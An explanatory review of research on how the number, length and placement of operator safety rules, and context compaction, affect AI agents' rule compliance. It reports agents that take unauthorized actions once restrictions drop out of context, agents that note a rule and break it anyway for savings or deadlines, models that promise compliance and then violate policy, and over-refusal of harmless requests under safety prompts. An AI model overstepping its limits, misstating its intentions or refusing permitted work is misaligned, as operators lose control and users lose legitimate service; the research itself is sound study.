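# How the Length and Placement of Safety Instructions Affect AI Agents' Compliance

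## What an agent's context holds and how a safety rule can fail in it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that gives it a task and lets it take actions, such as searching files, sending email, running commands or buying supplies. The company or developer that deploys the agent, its operator, usually controls it by writing rules into the text the model reads, such as "Never spend more than $100 without approval." How well agents obey these rules depends partly on the wording. It may also depend on how many other rules there are, how long the whole text is, where the rule appears in it, and whether the rule is still there at the end of a long session. Researchers have tested all of these, and their results conflict. Differences in the kind of rule each experiment tested and the kind of failure it could detect explain some of the conflict.

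### The loop and the text it builds up

A language model takes in a text, produces a continuation and stops. On its own it carries nothing over from one call to the next. The software around it, called the harness, turns it into an agent by calling it repeatedly. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a text and sends it to the model. The model answers with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the text and sends the whole text back. This repeats until the model answers with a message and no tool request, which can take hundreds of tool calls. According to Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, the entire difference between a chatbot and an agent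 is that an agent gets its own output back as new input.

An agent's context is everything the model can read when it produces its next output. Its length is counted in tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word. The context window is the maximum length. The system prompt, written by the operator, comes first and normally stays for the whole session. Descriptions of the available tools come with it, followed by the user's messages, the results of tool calls and the model's earlier outputs. Rules can appear in several of these parts. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) lists six places where an instruction to a coding agent can appear: the harness maker's defaults, the system prompt, tool descriptions, descriptions of skills (reusable instructions that load when the agent needs them), project files and the user's request.

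The operator's text takes up a small share of the context, and that share soon shrinks as the session continues. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives representative sizes for a session with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. About 7,900 tokens load before the user types anything, including 4,200 from the system prompt and 1,800 from the project's instruction file. The user's request adds 45 tokens, opening one source file adds 2,400, and running the tests adds 1,200. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains that nothing resets between steps. A long session therefore consists mostly of tool results and the agent's own work. When the window is nearly full, the harness uses compaction, which replaces the older history with a shorter version, usually a summary written by a model. The summary may omit instructions from early in the conversation.

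Safety text is often scarce. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 project instruction files for three coding agents. The median length ranged from about 335 to 535 words, depending on the agent. Their content analysis found security instructions in only 14.8% of files. Developers mostly used the files to explain how to run tests and how the code fits together.

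A rule at the top of the context can still affect an action 100,000 tokens later because of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. In the standard design, each time the model produces a token, it computes a score $s_i$ for every earlier token $i$ and turns the scores into weights, $w_i = e^{s_i} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$, which are positive and add up to one. It then blends information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their weights. This happens many times, in parallel and in successive layers, with different scoring each time. The model learns the scoring in training, so the weights depend more on learned relevance than on nearness. For example, when an agent is filling in an address field, a customer's name that appeared once, 80,000 tokens earlier, can get a large weight. Because the weights add up to one, each new token takes a share that could otherwise go to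 the rule, which is the basis for the argument that rules dilute in a long context. But a few tokens can score so high that the rest hardly count, so the formula alone doesn't determine how much a given rule is diluted.

### An office assistant with one rule

Suppose a company runs an office assistant whose system prompt tells it never to send customer records outside the company. The rule and its brief explanation take up 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words. That is 1.2% of the 13,000-token starting context, which also includes the rest of the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the first request. Over the day the assistant reads email threads, spreadsheets and calendar entries, and the tool results add 120,000 tokens, reducing the share to 0.1%. Late in the afternoon an employee asks the assistant to email the list of overdue accounts to an outside debt collector, and the assistant breaks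 the rule by sending it.

The rule's share of the text fell from 1.2% to 0.1%. Concluding that the rule's influence also fell would require evidence, because the way attention works doesn't by itself imply it. Four different failures could have produced the same outgoing email.

The assistant may have followed other rules at the expense of this one. If the system prompt holds sixty instructions, including "answer partners promptly" and "finish tasks without asking for confirmation", the assistant could just as easily have sent the records in the first minute of the session. Or the rule may have been present and uncontradicted, but had too little effect on the output because it was 120,000 tokens back or in the middle of a long policy document. The rule may also have been missing from the context. This is unlikely for the office assistant as described, because a harness normally keeps the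 system prompt through compaction, but if the assistant had read the rule in a policy file that morning, a summary at noon could have left it out. Finally, the assistant may have noted the rule and sent the records anyway because the employee said the deadline was five o'clock.

Each failure needs its own remedy. For example, repeating the rule every ten steps does not help when the model has already taken the rule into account and acted against it.

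| What went wrong | Evidence that would show it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Other rules compete with it | Compliance returns when neutral text of the same length replaces the other rules | Cut the rules, or rank them |
| It is too far back or buried | The rule is in the context, and moving or repeating it near the request restores compliance | Change its position, or restate it |
| It is gone | The text sent to the model at the moment of the action lacks the rule, and putting it back restores compliance | Have the harness keep it word for word |
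| The model notices it and acts against it | The model's reasoning mentions the rule, and it also breaks the rule in a short context | Reword the rule, change the model, or block the action in software |

### Telling the failures apart

Removal is the easiest failure to establish, because a harness can log exactly what it sent. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had a judge model check whether the summaries that coding agents wrote for themselves included the task's three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first compaction.

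A log can show that a rule was missing when an agent violated it, but it takes an experiment to show that the rule's absence caused the violation. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in simulated office and technical work in which a forbidden action became available partway through, while a permitted way to finish the job stayed open. When a summary replaced the history and omitted the restrictions, the agents took an unauthorized action in 87% of runs. When the summary kept the restrictions, they did so in none, so shortening the history did not by itself cause the violations. The experimenters omitted the restrictions on purpose, so the 87% figure measures the effect of losing a rule, not how often real summaries lose one.

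In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested an agent much like the office assistant, with a rule against emailing anyone outside the company's domain, along with eight other tasks. Chen made the same forbidden request under several conditions, among them the rule in full view, the history compacted, the rule kept word for word through compaction, and no rule at all. In the no-rule condition, which testers tend to skip, seven models took the action in 47% of runs on average. The 0% that Chen measured with the rule in view therefore reflects obedience to the rule, not just models that would have avoided the action anyway. Chen also checked whether length alone could explain the failures, and one model, GLM-5.1, never broke a visible rule in an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens. The office assistant's context is more than twenty times as long, so the check does little to rule out burial in a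 session of that size.

Competition and burial are harder to separate, because anything that lengthens the context also changes what is in it. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tried to separate them by adding 20 descriptions of cloud-computing tools to one version of a debugging session and descriptions of similar length with no cloud content to another. The cloud descriptions brought the context to about 12,600 tokens at the earliest test point. In the two models that got both versions, the content of the added text accounted for 62% to 100% of the loss in compliance. Gamage still attributes the loss to attention dilution, but the trials did not measure attention, and an effect that comes mostly from content fits competition at least as well as burial.

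Asking an agent whether it will follow a rule is easy but less informative than it seems. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) reports that every model tested committed to full compliance before every run, but the models then broke the policy under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Because the commitments were always the same, they could not predict which runs would break the policy. Having the agent restate its rules is a better test. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with hard constraints and pressed them over six turns to make their proposals more novel or more elaborate. The models restated the constraints almost perfectly along the way, yet between 7.9% and 93.4% of their final proposals, depending on the model, strayed from at least one constraint according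 to one judge model. A stricter judge found a higher rate for every model. Most of these departures stretched a constraint rather than flatly breaking it, and the constraints were limits on study designs, unrelated to safety.

Kruthof cautions that the brief was still in the context, so the probe tested whether the model could find and reproduce the constraints on demand, not whether it remembered them. The recital can rule out that the rule had been removed from the context. It cannot show whether the model missed the rule because it was buried or noticed and disregarded it, because the probe's question points the model to the rule and nothing in its ordinary work does.

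*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) provides the best evidence that models notice a rule and act against it. Twelve models played a purchasing assistant under an environmental regulation that required certified vendors for purchases over $1,000. The certified vendors cost nearly twice as much and delivered days later. The regulation was in the system prompt and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so neither distance nor compaction could play a part. The models chose an uncertified vendor 6,743 times, and their stated reasoning mentioned the regulation in 96% of those cases. Some of these choices broke no rule, because the count includes prompts that said certification was not mandatory, but the pattern holds without them. When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. When it added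 that a small fine was possible but unlikely, which gave the models a reason to weigh the fine against the savings, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%.

This result seems to conflict with that of Ying and colleagues, whose agents stayed within their limits, even under time pressure, as long as the limits were in their context. The most likely explanation is that those agents always had a permitted route to the same goal, while the purchasing assistant could obey only by doing worse at the goal given in its prompt. A test in which agents can comply without doing worse at their task will probably miss this failure.

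### Kinds of rule

The office assistant's rule, "Never send customer records outside the company," is an in-context rule, which reaches the model only through written instructions. A built-in norm is a rule that a model tends to follow from training alone, such as refusing to disclose a customer's identity number. Some requests would violate both. Many models would refuse to email a file of identity numbers to a stranger even without the company's rule, but sending a list of overdue accounts to a business partner is ordinary office work that only this rule forbids. Chen's tasks included both kinds of rule, and compaction raised violations of company policies by 50 percentage points and violations of built-in norms by only 6. An operator who tests with the identity numbers will therefore learn little about whether the model still follows the company's own rule.

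Running the task again without the rule shows how much the rule changes the agent's behavior. Huang and colleagues used such runs and their own annotation to identify which of their rules conflicted with a coding agent's default behavior. All twelve of their models scored lower on those rules than on the full set, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. The rules covered matters such as workflow and code style, and most were not safety rules.

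Rules are also either prohibitions or requirements, which Gamage calls omission and commission constraints. They fail differently in long sessions. One reason may be that each time an agent follows a requirement, such as beginning every reply with a status line, it adds an example to its context that it can copy later, while following a prohibition adds no such example. A missing status line is also easy to notice, but a leaked record may go unnoticed until somebody looks for it.

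Some rules apply to every output, and others apply only when a certain request arrives. This distinction matters most for interpreting the evidence. Most safety rules are conditional, but most experiments have tested rules that apply to every output, which are easier to score. The customer-records rule, for example, doesn't apply for 120,000 tokens, and then the agent must follow it the first time it does. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared seven earlier benchmarks of instruction following and found that only two included conditional rules. In its own test, which drew on the prompts of 50 real agent applications, all fifteen models obeyed conditional rules less often than plainly stated ones. GPT-4o, for example, obeyed conditional rules 35.1% of the time and plainly stated ones 58.0% of the time. Those models are old now, so their exact scores matter little, but the gap is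 a reason not to assume that results for one kind of rule hold for the other.

For a conditional rule, the compliance rate (the share of trials in which the agent obeys the rule) is meaningful only if every trial gives the agent an occasion to break it. In the main experiment of Ying and colleagues, agents that had lost their restrictions committed no violations in runs where no forbidden action was available. The office assistant would likewise have a perfect record after a hundred sessions with no occasion to break its rule, whether or not the rule was still in its context.

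Gamage's eight rules all apply to every response. They include beginning with a status line, avoiding bullet points and never using the word "however". Gamage argues that a ban on bullet points has the same structure as a ban on disclosing internal server names, since both suppress something the model would naturally write, but adds that nobody has yet tested whether compliance with the two fades at the same rate. One difference that could matter is that a model writing a long incident report may be inclined to use bullet points in every paragraph, but risks disclosing a server name only when it is about to write one.

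## Deciding how many rules to include

Operators tend to add a rule for each new problem. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), a study of the rule files that developers write for AI coding tools, found that 50% to 80% of the changes were additions. Each addition might make an agent less likely to obey the existing rules. Researchers have measured this with two rates. The per-rule rate is the share of individual rules that a model obeys, and the joint rate is the share of outputs in which it obeys all of them. In one experiment with ten rules, GPT-4o had a per-rule rate of 85% and a joint rate of 21%. Which rate an operator needs depends on when the rule applies. Almost all the rules in these experiments concern wording, format or code style, and none of the experiments that varied the number of rules tested safety rules.

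### Keyword tests, 2025 and 2026

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of long rule lists. In its benchmark, IFScale, a model must write a business report that contains every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. A program then checks the report for each exact word, such as "accountability". With 500 words on the list, the best of the 20 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, included only 68% of them.

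Accuracy declined in three ways as the list of words grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 stayed nearly perfect through 150 words or more and then dropped. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout fell steeply early on and leveled off around 10%. With 100 words, Gemini 2.5 Pro included 98% of them and Claude 3.5 Haiku included 43%. Models also missed words late in the list more often than early ones, especially in lists of 150 to 200 words. Beyond 300 words the errors spread more evenly, so putting the important words first helped less. Most models' reports stayed coherent, so reading them would not have revealed how many words were missing.

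Newer models have passed those limits. In 2026 Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI applications, reran the test and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest of the four newer models, began dropping words at around 750. The rule of thumb that models cannot follow more than 150 to 200 instructions, which Arize traces to IFScale, is therefore out of date even on the task it came from.

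The number of required words a model can include is a poor guide to how many rules of other kinds it can follow. A required word can go almost anywhere in a report, and including it seldom makes another word harder to include. GPT-5.5 can include thousands of required words, but in another 2026 experiment, described below, it satisfied seven rules about the form of a short text less than half the time.

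### Why the joint rate falls

If a model follows each rule with probability $p$, independently of the others, it follows all $n$ rules with probability $p^n$.

| Chance of keeping each rule | All of 10 | All of 20 | All of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

To follow all 40 rules at once 95% of the time, a model must follow each one with probability $0.95^{1/40}$, or about 99.87%. Confirming that rate for a single rule with 95% confidence would take about 2,300 consecutive trials without a violation.

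This calculation assumes that rules don't interfere with one another. Adding a fiftieth rule leaves the other forty-nine as reliable as before and adds one more chance to fail. A falling joint rate is therefore not evidence of instruction dilution, the claim that a rule loses influence as other text or rules accumulate around it. If rules did interfere, $p$ itself would fall, and the model would follow a given rule less often alongside other rules than alone on the same tasks.

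Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) ran that comparison in *When Instructions Multiply*. They gave models writing tasks with one to ten rules and programming tasks with one to six. They chose rules that a single answer could satisfy together, and used a program to check compliance with each one. The fourth column below shows $p^n$, the predicted rate of following all $n$ rules, where $p$ is the average compliance rate for one rule alone.

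| Model and task | Rate for one rule alone | Per-rule rate with all rules | Joint rate predicted from one rule alone | Joint rate observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ten writing rules | 94% | 85% | 54% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten writing rules | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% |
| GPT-4o, six coding rules | 93% | 94% | 65% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, six coding rules | 96% | 80% | 78% | 1% |

GPT-4o's coding results show accumulation without interference. It followed each rule as often alongside other rules as alone, but its joint rate, the share of answers that followed every rule, still fell from 93% to 68%. On the writing tasks, it also followed each rule less often when other rules were present, so the joint rate fell much further than accumulation can explain. Across six models with ten writing rules, multiplying the success rates for each rule alone gave estimates of the joint rate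 that were off by 34 percentage points on average. Using the rates measured with the rules together reduced the error to 2 points. Failures on different rules were therefore close to independent within an answer, but the models followed each rule less reliably when the rules were combined.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1% result comes largely from one rule, a limit of 79 characters per line of code. The model followed this rule 97% of the time when it was the only one given, but 2% of the time when it was given with the other five. One of those five required a software license notice, and a long line in the notice would have broken the limit, although Harada and colleagues don't identify the cause of the drop. An average over rules can hide a drop this large, so an operator should check the rate for each rule that matters.

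The same researchers found that they could predict the joint rate from the number of rules alone. A simple statistical model fitted to results for one to nine writing rules predicted the joint rate for ten with an average error of 3 points. Using the model saves testing every combination, but it works because the tenth rule comes from the same pool as the first nine. An operator with nine formatting rules could not use it to predict the effect of adding a spending limit.

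### Conflict and load

A per-rule compliance rate can fall because the rules conflict or because the list is too long for the model to keep track of. An operator can rewrite conflicting rules, but the only remedy for a list that is too long is to shorten it.

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, show how much conflicts between rules can contribute to lower compliance. They drew up to twenty rules at random from a pool of 22 without screening out conflicts, reasoning that nobody screens real prompts either. With one rule, all three models complied about 96% of the time. With twenty, the per-rule rate was 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. They also tested every pair of rules, comparing how often a model followed both with the product of its rates for each rule alone. Fifteen of the 231 pairs were logically impossible to follow.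 The rule requiring JSON, a data format that programs read, was incompatible with nine others. About 12% of the remaining pairs also did worse than predicted, though that figure depends on the statistical threshold.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, argues that most such tests fail to separate the number of rules from the difficulty of the task. Rules about length, paragraphs and punctuation all govern the same text, so each new rule leaves fewer acceptable answers even when no rules conflict. Kutomanov's alternative test uses a stream of random nouns and a list of substitutions, such as replacing "lake" with "stone" wherever it occurs. The substitutions don't affect one another, and each replacement is clearly right or wrong.

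Accuracy still fell as the list grew. GPT-4o mini made 95% of replacements correctly with about 37 or 38 rules. When every word in the text called for a replacement, its accuracy was down to 95% with only 18 or 19 rules. The model is old and small, so the numbers matter less than the method, which shows that a heavier load can reduce compliance even when the instructions don't conflict. The 95% rate is per replacement, so if each of 37 rules applied once and failures were independent, the whole text would be correct only about 15% of the time.

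### Where the limit of six rules comes from

More recently, *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) reported that even the best models can reliably follow only about six rules. Fifteen models wrote short texts under one to twelve rules drawn from 36 types, such as using an exact number of paragraphs, avoiding a letter or leaving out a given word. Averaged over the models, the per-rule compliance rate with $k$ rules closely followed $72.0\% \times 0.922^{k-1}$, so each added rule cut the rate to about 92% of its previous value.

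This decay factor, fitted separately to each model, ranged from 0.721 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 0.977 for Claude 4.7 Opus. It measures how fast compliance falls, not how high it is. GPT-5.5 had a lower decay factor than Claude 4.7 Opus but was the best model overall, with a per-rule compliance rate of 79.8% compared with 67.0% for Opus. The factor can also change for the same model, as DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 0.730 to 0.877 when it had more room to write its answer.

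Vasileva defines a model's limit as the smallest number of rules at which its joint rate drops below 50%. GPT-5.5's limit was seven, so six is the most it could satisfy together at least half the time. The limit was three or fewer for 12 of the 15 models. An operator who needs 90% compliance would almost certainly have to use fewer than six rules of this kind. The paper's discussion mentions six alongside a 90% target, but that figure comes from the 50% threshold. Asking the models to plan first did not raise the limit. Having them check and revise their answers, or giving them five attempts, raised it by one or two rules at most.

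Vasileva argues that this collapse comes from accumulation and not from interference between particular rules, because failures within an answer were nearly uncorrelated. The average correlation between two rules' failures was 0.07, where zero would mean that knowing whether one rule failed doesn't help predict whether the other did. That is good evidence for multiplying the per-rule compliance rates, but it doesn't rule out interference. If a license notice made a model break the line-length rule every time, the line-length rule would fail in every answer subject to both rules, and a constant failure can't show up as a correlation. The test also excluded combinations of rules that no answer could satisfy, which removed the worst conflicts that Anand and Chattaraj found. The per-rule compliance rate also fell as rules were added, which suggests that the rules were harder to follow together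 than separately.

### One safety rule among many

Joint compliance is the right measure when all the rules apply to one output. If a program rejects any report that lacks the right format, length or headings, a report that meets only two of these requirements fails. Suppose the office assistant's system prompt holds sixty rules and the assistant keeps each 99.5% of the time. If all sixty applied to one message, it would keep them all only 74% of the time. But its customer-records rule can be measured separately. When an employee asks the assistant to email a debt collector, a missing status line or a late reply to a partner does not leak any records.

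The other fifty-nine rules matter to the records rule only if they make the assistant less likely to keep it. If it keeps the rule 99.5% of the time with or without them, they do no harm on this point. If they lower the rate to 97%, violations are six times as frequent. If requests to send records outside are independent, the chance of a year without a leak is the compliance rate raised to the power of the number of requests, not the number of rules. At 99.5%, an assistant that gets 200 such requests a year has a 37% chance of finishing the year without a leak.

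All the studies described so far report per-rule rates, and two of them (Harada and colleagues; Vasileva) break those rates down by type of rule. The main result of Eliav's study of rule count and placement, by contrast, is a joint rate, which fell to nearly zero by 80 rules for all five models. An operator cannot tell from that result whether compliance with any particular rule fell.

The breakdowns suggest that models follow simple prohibitions more reliably than most rules. In Vasileva's test, models left out a forbidden word 98% of the time when that was the only rule, and with eight or more rules they did so at 89% of that rate. A ban on naming an internal server would require much the same behavior. Kutomanov also summarizes an experiment by Mittal in which giving models a harder task alongside their format rules hardly affected compliance with prohibitions. Gamage found that compliance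 with prohibitions declines over long sessions, which does not contradict these results because they concern different conditions.

For a safety rule, though, retaining 89% is not reassuring, because it means failures rose from 2% to about 13%. Some of those failures may have been missing answers rather than forbidden words. DeepSeek V4 Pro's per-rule and joint rates were both 22.4%, which suggests that it usually satisfied all the rules or none, and some other models often refused. An agent that sends no email hasn't leaked anything, so a benchmark that counts missing answers as failures can overstate the danger.

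Tests with conditional rules are closer to the office assistant's situation, but their results conflict. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) added increasing numbers of if-then rules to the system prompt of a real text-adventure game, and the models' performance fell toward zero. Those models are now old, and the rules governed a game. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), a study of project instruction files, cites earlier work in which neither the length of the file nor the presence of conflicting policies changed how often agents complied with a given policy.

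The $p^n$ formula is also inaccurate for real prompts. Qi and colleagues found that AGENTIF prompts contain 11.9 rules on average and that o1-mini, the model with the highest per-rule rate, followed 59.8% of rules. If failures were independent, o1-mini would follow every rule in about 0.2% of prompts, but it did so in 26.9%, and the best model on this measure did so in 27.2%. This is probably because failures cluster in prompts with many or difficult rules. The benchmark also excludes conditional rules that weren't triggered, so some prompts were scored on fewer rules than they contained. An operator should therefore measure how often a model follows every rule in a real prompt, rather than calculate it from an average per-rule rate.

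Shortening the list of rules would do little to prevent violations by an agent that has already found the relevant rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gave twelve models unsupervised office tasks that they could complete only by overriding someone else's authority, such as an approver's sign-off. Almost all violations came after the agent had read the rule, and in most of the runs that the researchers judged, the agent had written the rule down before acting.

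### Dropping, merging, ranking and loading rules

The easiest rules to drop are those that don't change the agent's behavior. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited a conversational agent in two studies. The agent was instructed to ask one question at a time in only one of them, but about 40% of its turns contained several questions in both. Developers can find such rules by running the task with and without each one, as long as the trials give the agent a reason to break it.

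Old rules are worth checking in the same way. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, 76% of the relevant code complied with a rule when developers introduced it, and about 65% complied after four or five rounds of changes. The study suggests outdated rules as one possible cause.

Operators can merge rules that overlap. For example, a ban on emailing customer records to outsiders and a ban on uploading them to outside websites can become one ban on sending them outside by any means. Anand and Chattaraj had a model rewrite each list by grouping the rules, merging those that overlapped and noting which should win in a conflict. With eight to twenty rules, the rewrite raised the per-rule compliance rate by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made no reliable difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Padding the list to a similar length or only reordering it did not produce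 these gains. An operator using a strong model should therefore not expect much from this kind of rewrite alone.

Both dropping and merging rules can change what a policy means. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for models that check conversations against written safety policies, includes exceptions that waive a violation and conditions that turn a normally acceptable act into one. In one example, a question about including location data in research triggers a requirement for written consent. If a shorter policy omits that condition, a model can follow every remaining rule and still fail to protect people's location data.

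Ranking the rules deals with conflicts that the operator can foresee. The office assistant's prompt could state that the records rule overrides the instruction to answer partners promptly. Without such a statement, which rule gets followed will depend on the model. When Vasileva gave models pairs of rules that no text could satisfy together, they tended to break the same rule each time. For instance, they usually followed a ban on digits and never met a competing requirement to include numbers with a given sum. This tendency may not match the operator's priorities, and nobody has shown that it carries over to safety rules. Anand and Chattaraj's rewrite included notes on priority, but they did not measure the effect of those notes separately.

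The last option is to keep specialized rules out of the prompt until the agent needs them. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested this with a company's service outage policy that required agents to offer a credit once if a customer declined an extension and asked for a refund. Agents that loaded the policy on demand recorded the offer in 20 of 30 trials, the same number as agents with everything in one prompt. A system that divided the work among several agents recorded it in 14. With so few trials, a moderate difference could have been missed, but the results show no sign that a shorter prompt improved compliance.

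Loading rules on demand also creates the risk that an agent never loads a rule it needs. That risk is smaller for a refund procedure, because an agent that receives a refund request has a clear reason to look for one. Nothing in an employee's request to email a spreadsheet signals that the customer-records rule applies, so that rule belongs in the system prompt.

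## Deciding how long and detailed the safety text should be

An operator can state a rule in one sentence or in several pages. The office assistant's rule about customer records is about 110 words long with its explanation, and the company's lawyers might prefer to paste in the whole data-protection policy. In the experiments below, adding as few as 20 to 50 words of safety text often made violations much rarer. There is far less evidence on whether further text helps. The most thorough study of length found that agents followed a rule about as often in a 500-line instruction file as in a 25-line one. However, the rule was a trivial one about code comments, and the study lengthened only the text around it.

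### What a short safety passage changes

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models simulated tools in regulated settings such as drug trials, finance and education. They made requests the agents should have refused, such as compiling everything on the patients in a trial. Most of the requests used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. The system prompt ended with a 48-word safety passage, a 40-word passage encouraging the agent to use its tools, or neither. The safety passage required the agent to check that an action was authorized before calling any tool, to leave sensitive personal data alone unless it had explicit permission, and to explain a refusal instead of going ahead. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent attempted no forbidden tool call.

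| Model | Nothing added | Safety passage | Tool-use passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

The safety passage lowered every model's violation rate, by between 15 and 42 percentage points. Claude's rate fell by the fewest points but had the least room to improve, and it still dropped by three quarters, from 20% to 5%. GPT-5.2's rate fell by the most points, but the model still attempted a forbidden call in 27% of runs. The tool-use passage, an ordinary 40-word instruction to be thorough, made five of the six models less safe. DeepSeek was the exception because, for unclear reasons, the passage led it to use its tools less. It made no tool calls in 35% of those runs, compared with 7% when nothing was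 added.

That exception points to a weakness in the measure, which counts any run without a tool call as safe. Claude called no tools in 74% of runs even with nothing added. In runs with at least one tool call, all six models performed similarly, avoiding forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. The safety passage raised DeepSeek's share of safe runs by 17 percentage points overall, but by only 5 points among runs with at least one tool call.

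An agent should call no tools in response to a forbidden request, but it should still handle permitted ones. The experiment can't show whether agents stopped working on permitted requests. Cartagena and Teixeira included such requests only to check how often agents made forbidden calls while handling them, and an agent that refused every permitted request would have scored 0%. The rate was 1.8% with nothing added and 1.9% with the safety passage.

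An even shorter passage seems to help. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) ran twelve agents through 1,072 simulated work scenarios in which another model, playing the user, pressed the agent to overstep its authority or cut corners. Each scenario ran twice with different prompts. One told the agent that it was trusted to operate independently within its normal scope. The other warned in 21 words that actions outside normal operations were strictly prohibited and that the agent must attend to the safety risks of its actions. Across both prompts, a judge model rated 47.1% of runs unsafe.

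The warning lowered the unsafe rate for most models, and several with medium or high rates improved substantially. The two Claude models had little room to improve because their rates were already below 10%. The warning helped least with failures caused by misleading information, outside inducements or a long chain of steps, probably because a general reminder to be careful doesn't help an agent decide which source to believe when a summary contradicts the records behind it.

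Jia and colleagues did not test a prompt with neither passage, so the trusting prompt may account for some of the difference by making agents bolder. The tool-use passage in *Mind the GAP* shows that encouragement can have that effect. Cartagena and Teixeira compared prompts containing safety text with an unaltered prompt, which is better evidence that adding safety text helps.

Jia and colleagues also measured over-refusal, which they defined as refusing or stopping when a safe way to advance the task was available. It ranged from 1.8% of runs for Llama-3.3-70B to 25.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures combine both prompts, so they can't show whether the warning increased over-refusal. A model can have a low violation rate without over-refusing often. GLM-5.1, for example, acted unsafely in 16.1% of these runs, over-refused in 8.9%, and made progress on its task more often than any other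 model.

### Short and long safety prompts

The clearest evidence that safety text can increase over-refusal comes from chat models, which answer questions without taking actions. In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three small Qwen3 models on harmful requests and on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A judge model scored the answers. The short prompt used 26 words to remind the model that it could not answer questions that violated the law, regulations or its own safety policies. Wang and colleagues also let models look up relevant entries in a document of 107 safety rules, before and after training them to use the rules well. Each cell in the table gives the share of harmful requests that got a safe answer, followed by the share of harmless requests that the model refused.

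| Setting | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 66% / 6% | 69% / 5% | 74% / 6% |
| Short reminder | 78% / 13% | 84% / 13% | 89% / 14% |
| Rules looked up, untrained | 93% / 23% | 97% / 23% | 98% / 28% |
| Rules looked up, trained | 99% / 6% | 99% / 4% | 99% / 6% |

The reminder made answers to harmful requests safer by 12 to 15 points and at least doubled over-refusal. Most of the extra refusals came from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests chosen because models tend to refuse them. On that set, the refusal rate rose from 15–20% to 41–47%. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests that sound harmful, it rose by less than two points. An agent whose permitted work rarely resembles forbidden work may therefore lose little from the reminder. The office assistant would lose more, because sending customer records to colleagues looks a lot like sending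 them to outsiders.

The long prompt in the same study was only about 80 words. It named 21 categories of prohibited content, from violence to biosafety, and told the model to refuse briefly and to resist attempts to get around the rules through role-play. It made answers to harmful requests safer than the short reminder did, but models also refused more harmless requests. Wang and colleagues found that models given the long prompt tended to assign a request to one of the named categories even when it didn't apply. The same thing happened when the prompt contained three rules retrieved from the document, so the problem wasn't limited to bare category names.

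These prompts differed in more than length. The long one named topics, explicitly told the models to refuse and explained how, and any of these could have made the models more cautious. Most of the harmful requests were for things that models tend to refuse from training alone. The experiment therefore shows how safety text strengthens a built-in norm, and it may not predict well how a longer explanation would affect compliance with a company's own rule about customer records.

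Training on safety rules is an alternative to putting them in the context. Wang and colleagues compared the short reminder with an existing method that trains a model on examples of reasoning about written safety policies, mixed with examples of harmless requests. For the 8B and 14B models, the reminder worked about as well as the training. The 14B model gave safe answers to 89% of harmful requests with the reminder, with 14% over-refusal, and to 88% after the training, with 15% over-refusal. For the smallest model, training produced more safe answers but also more over-refusal.

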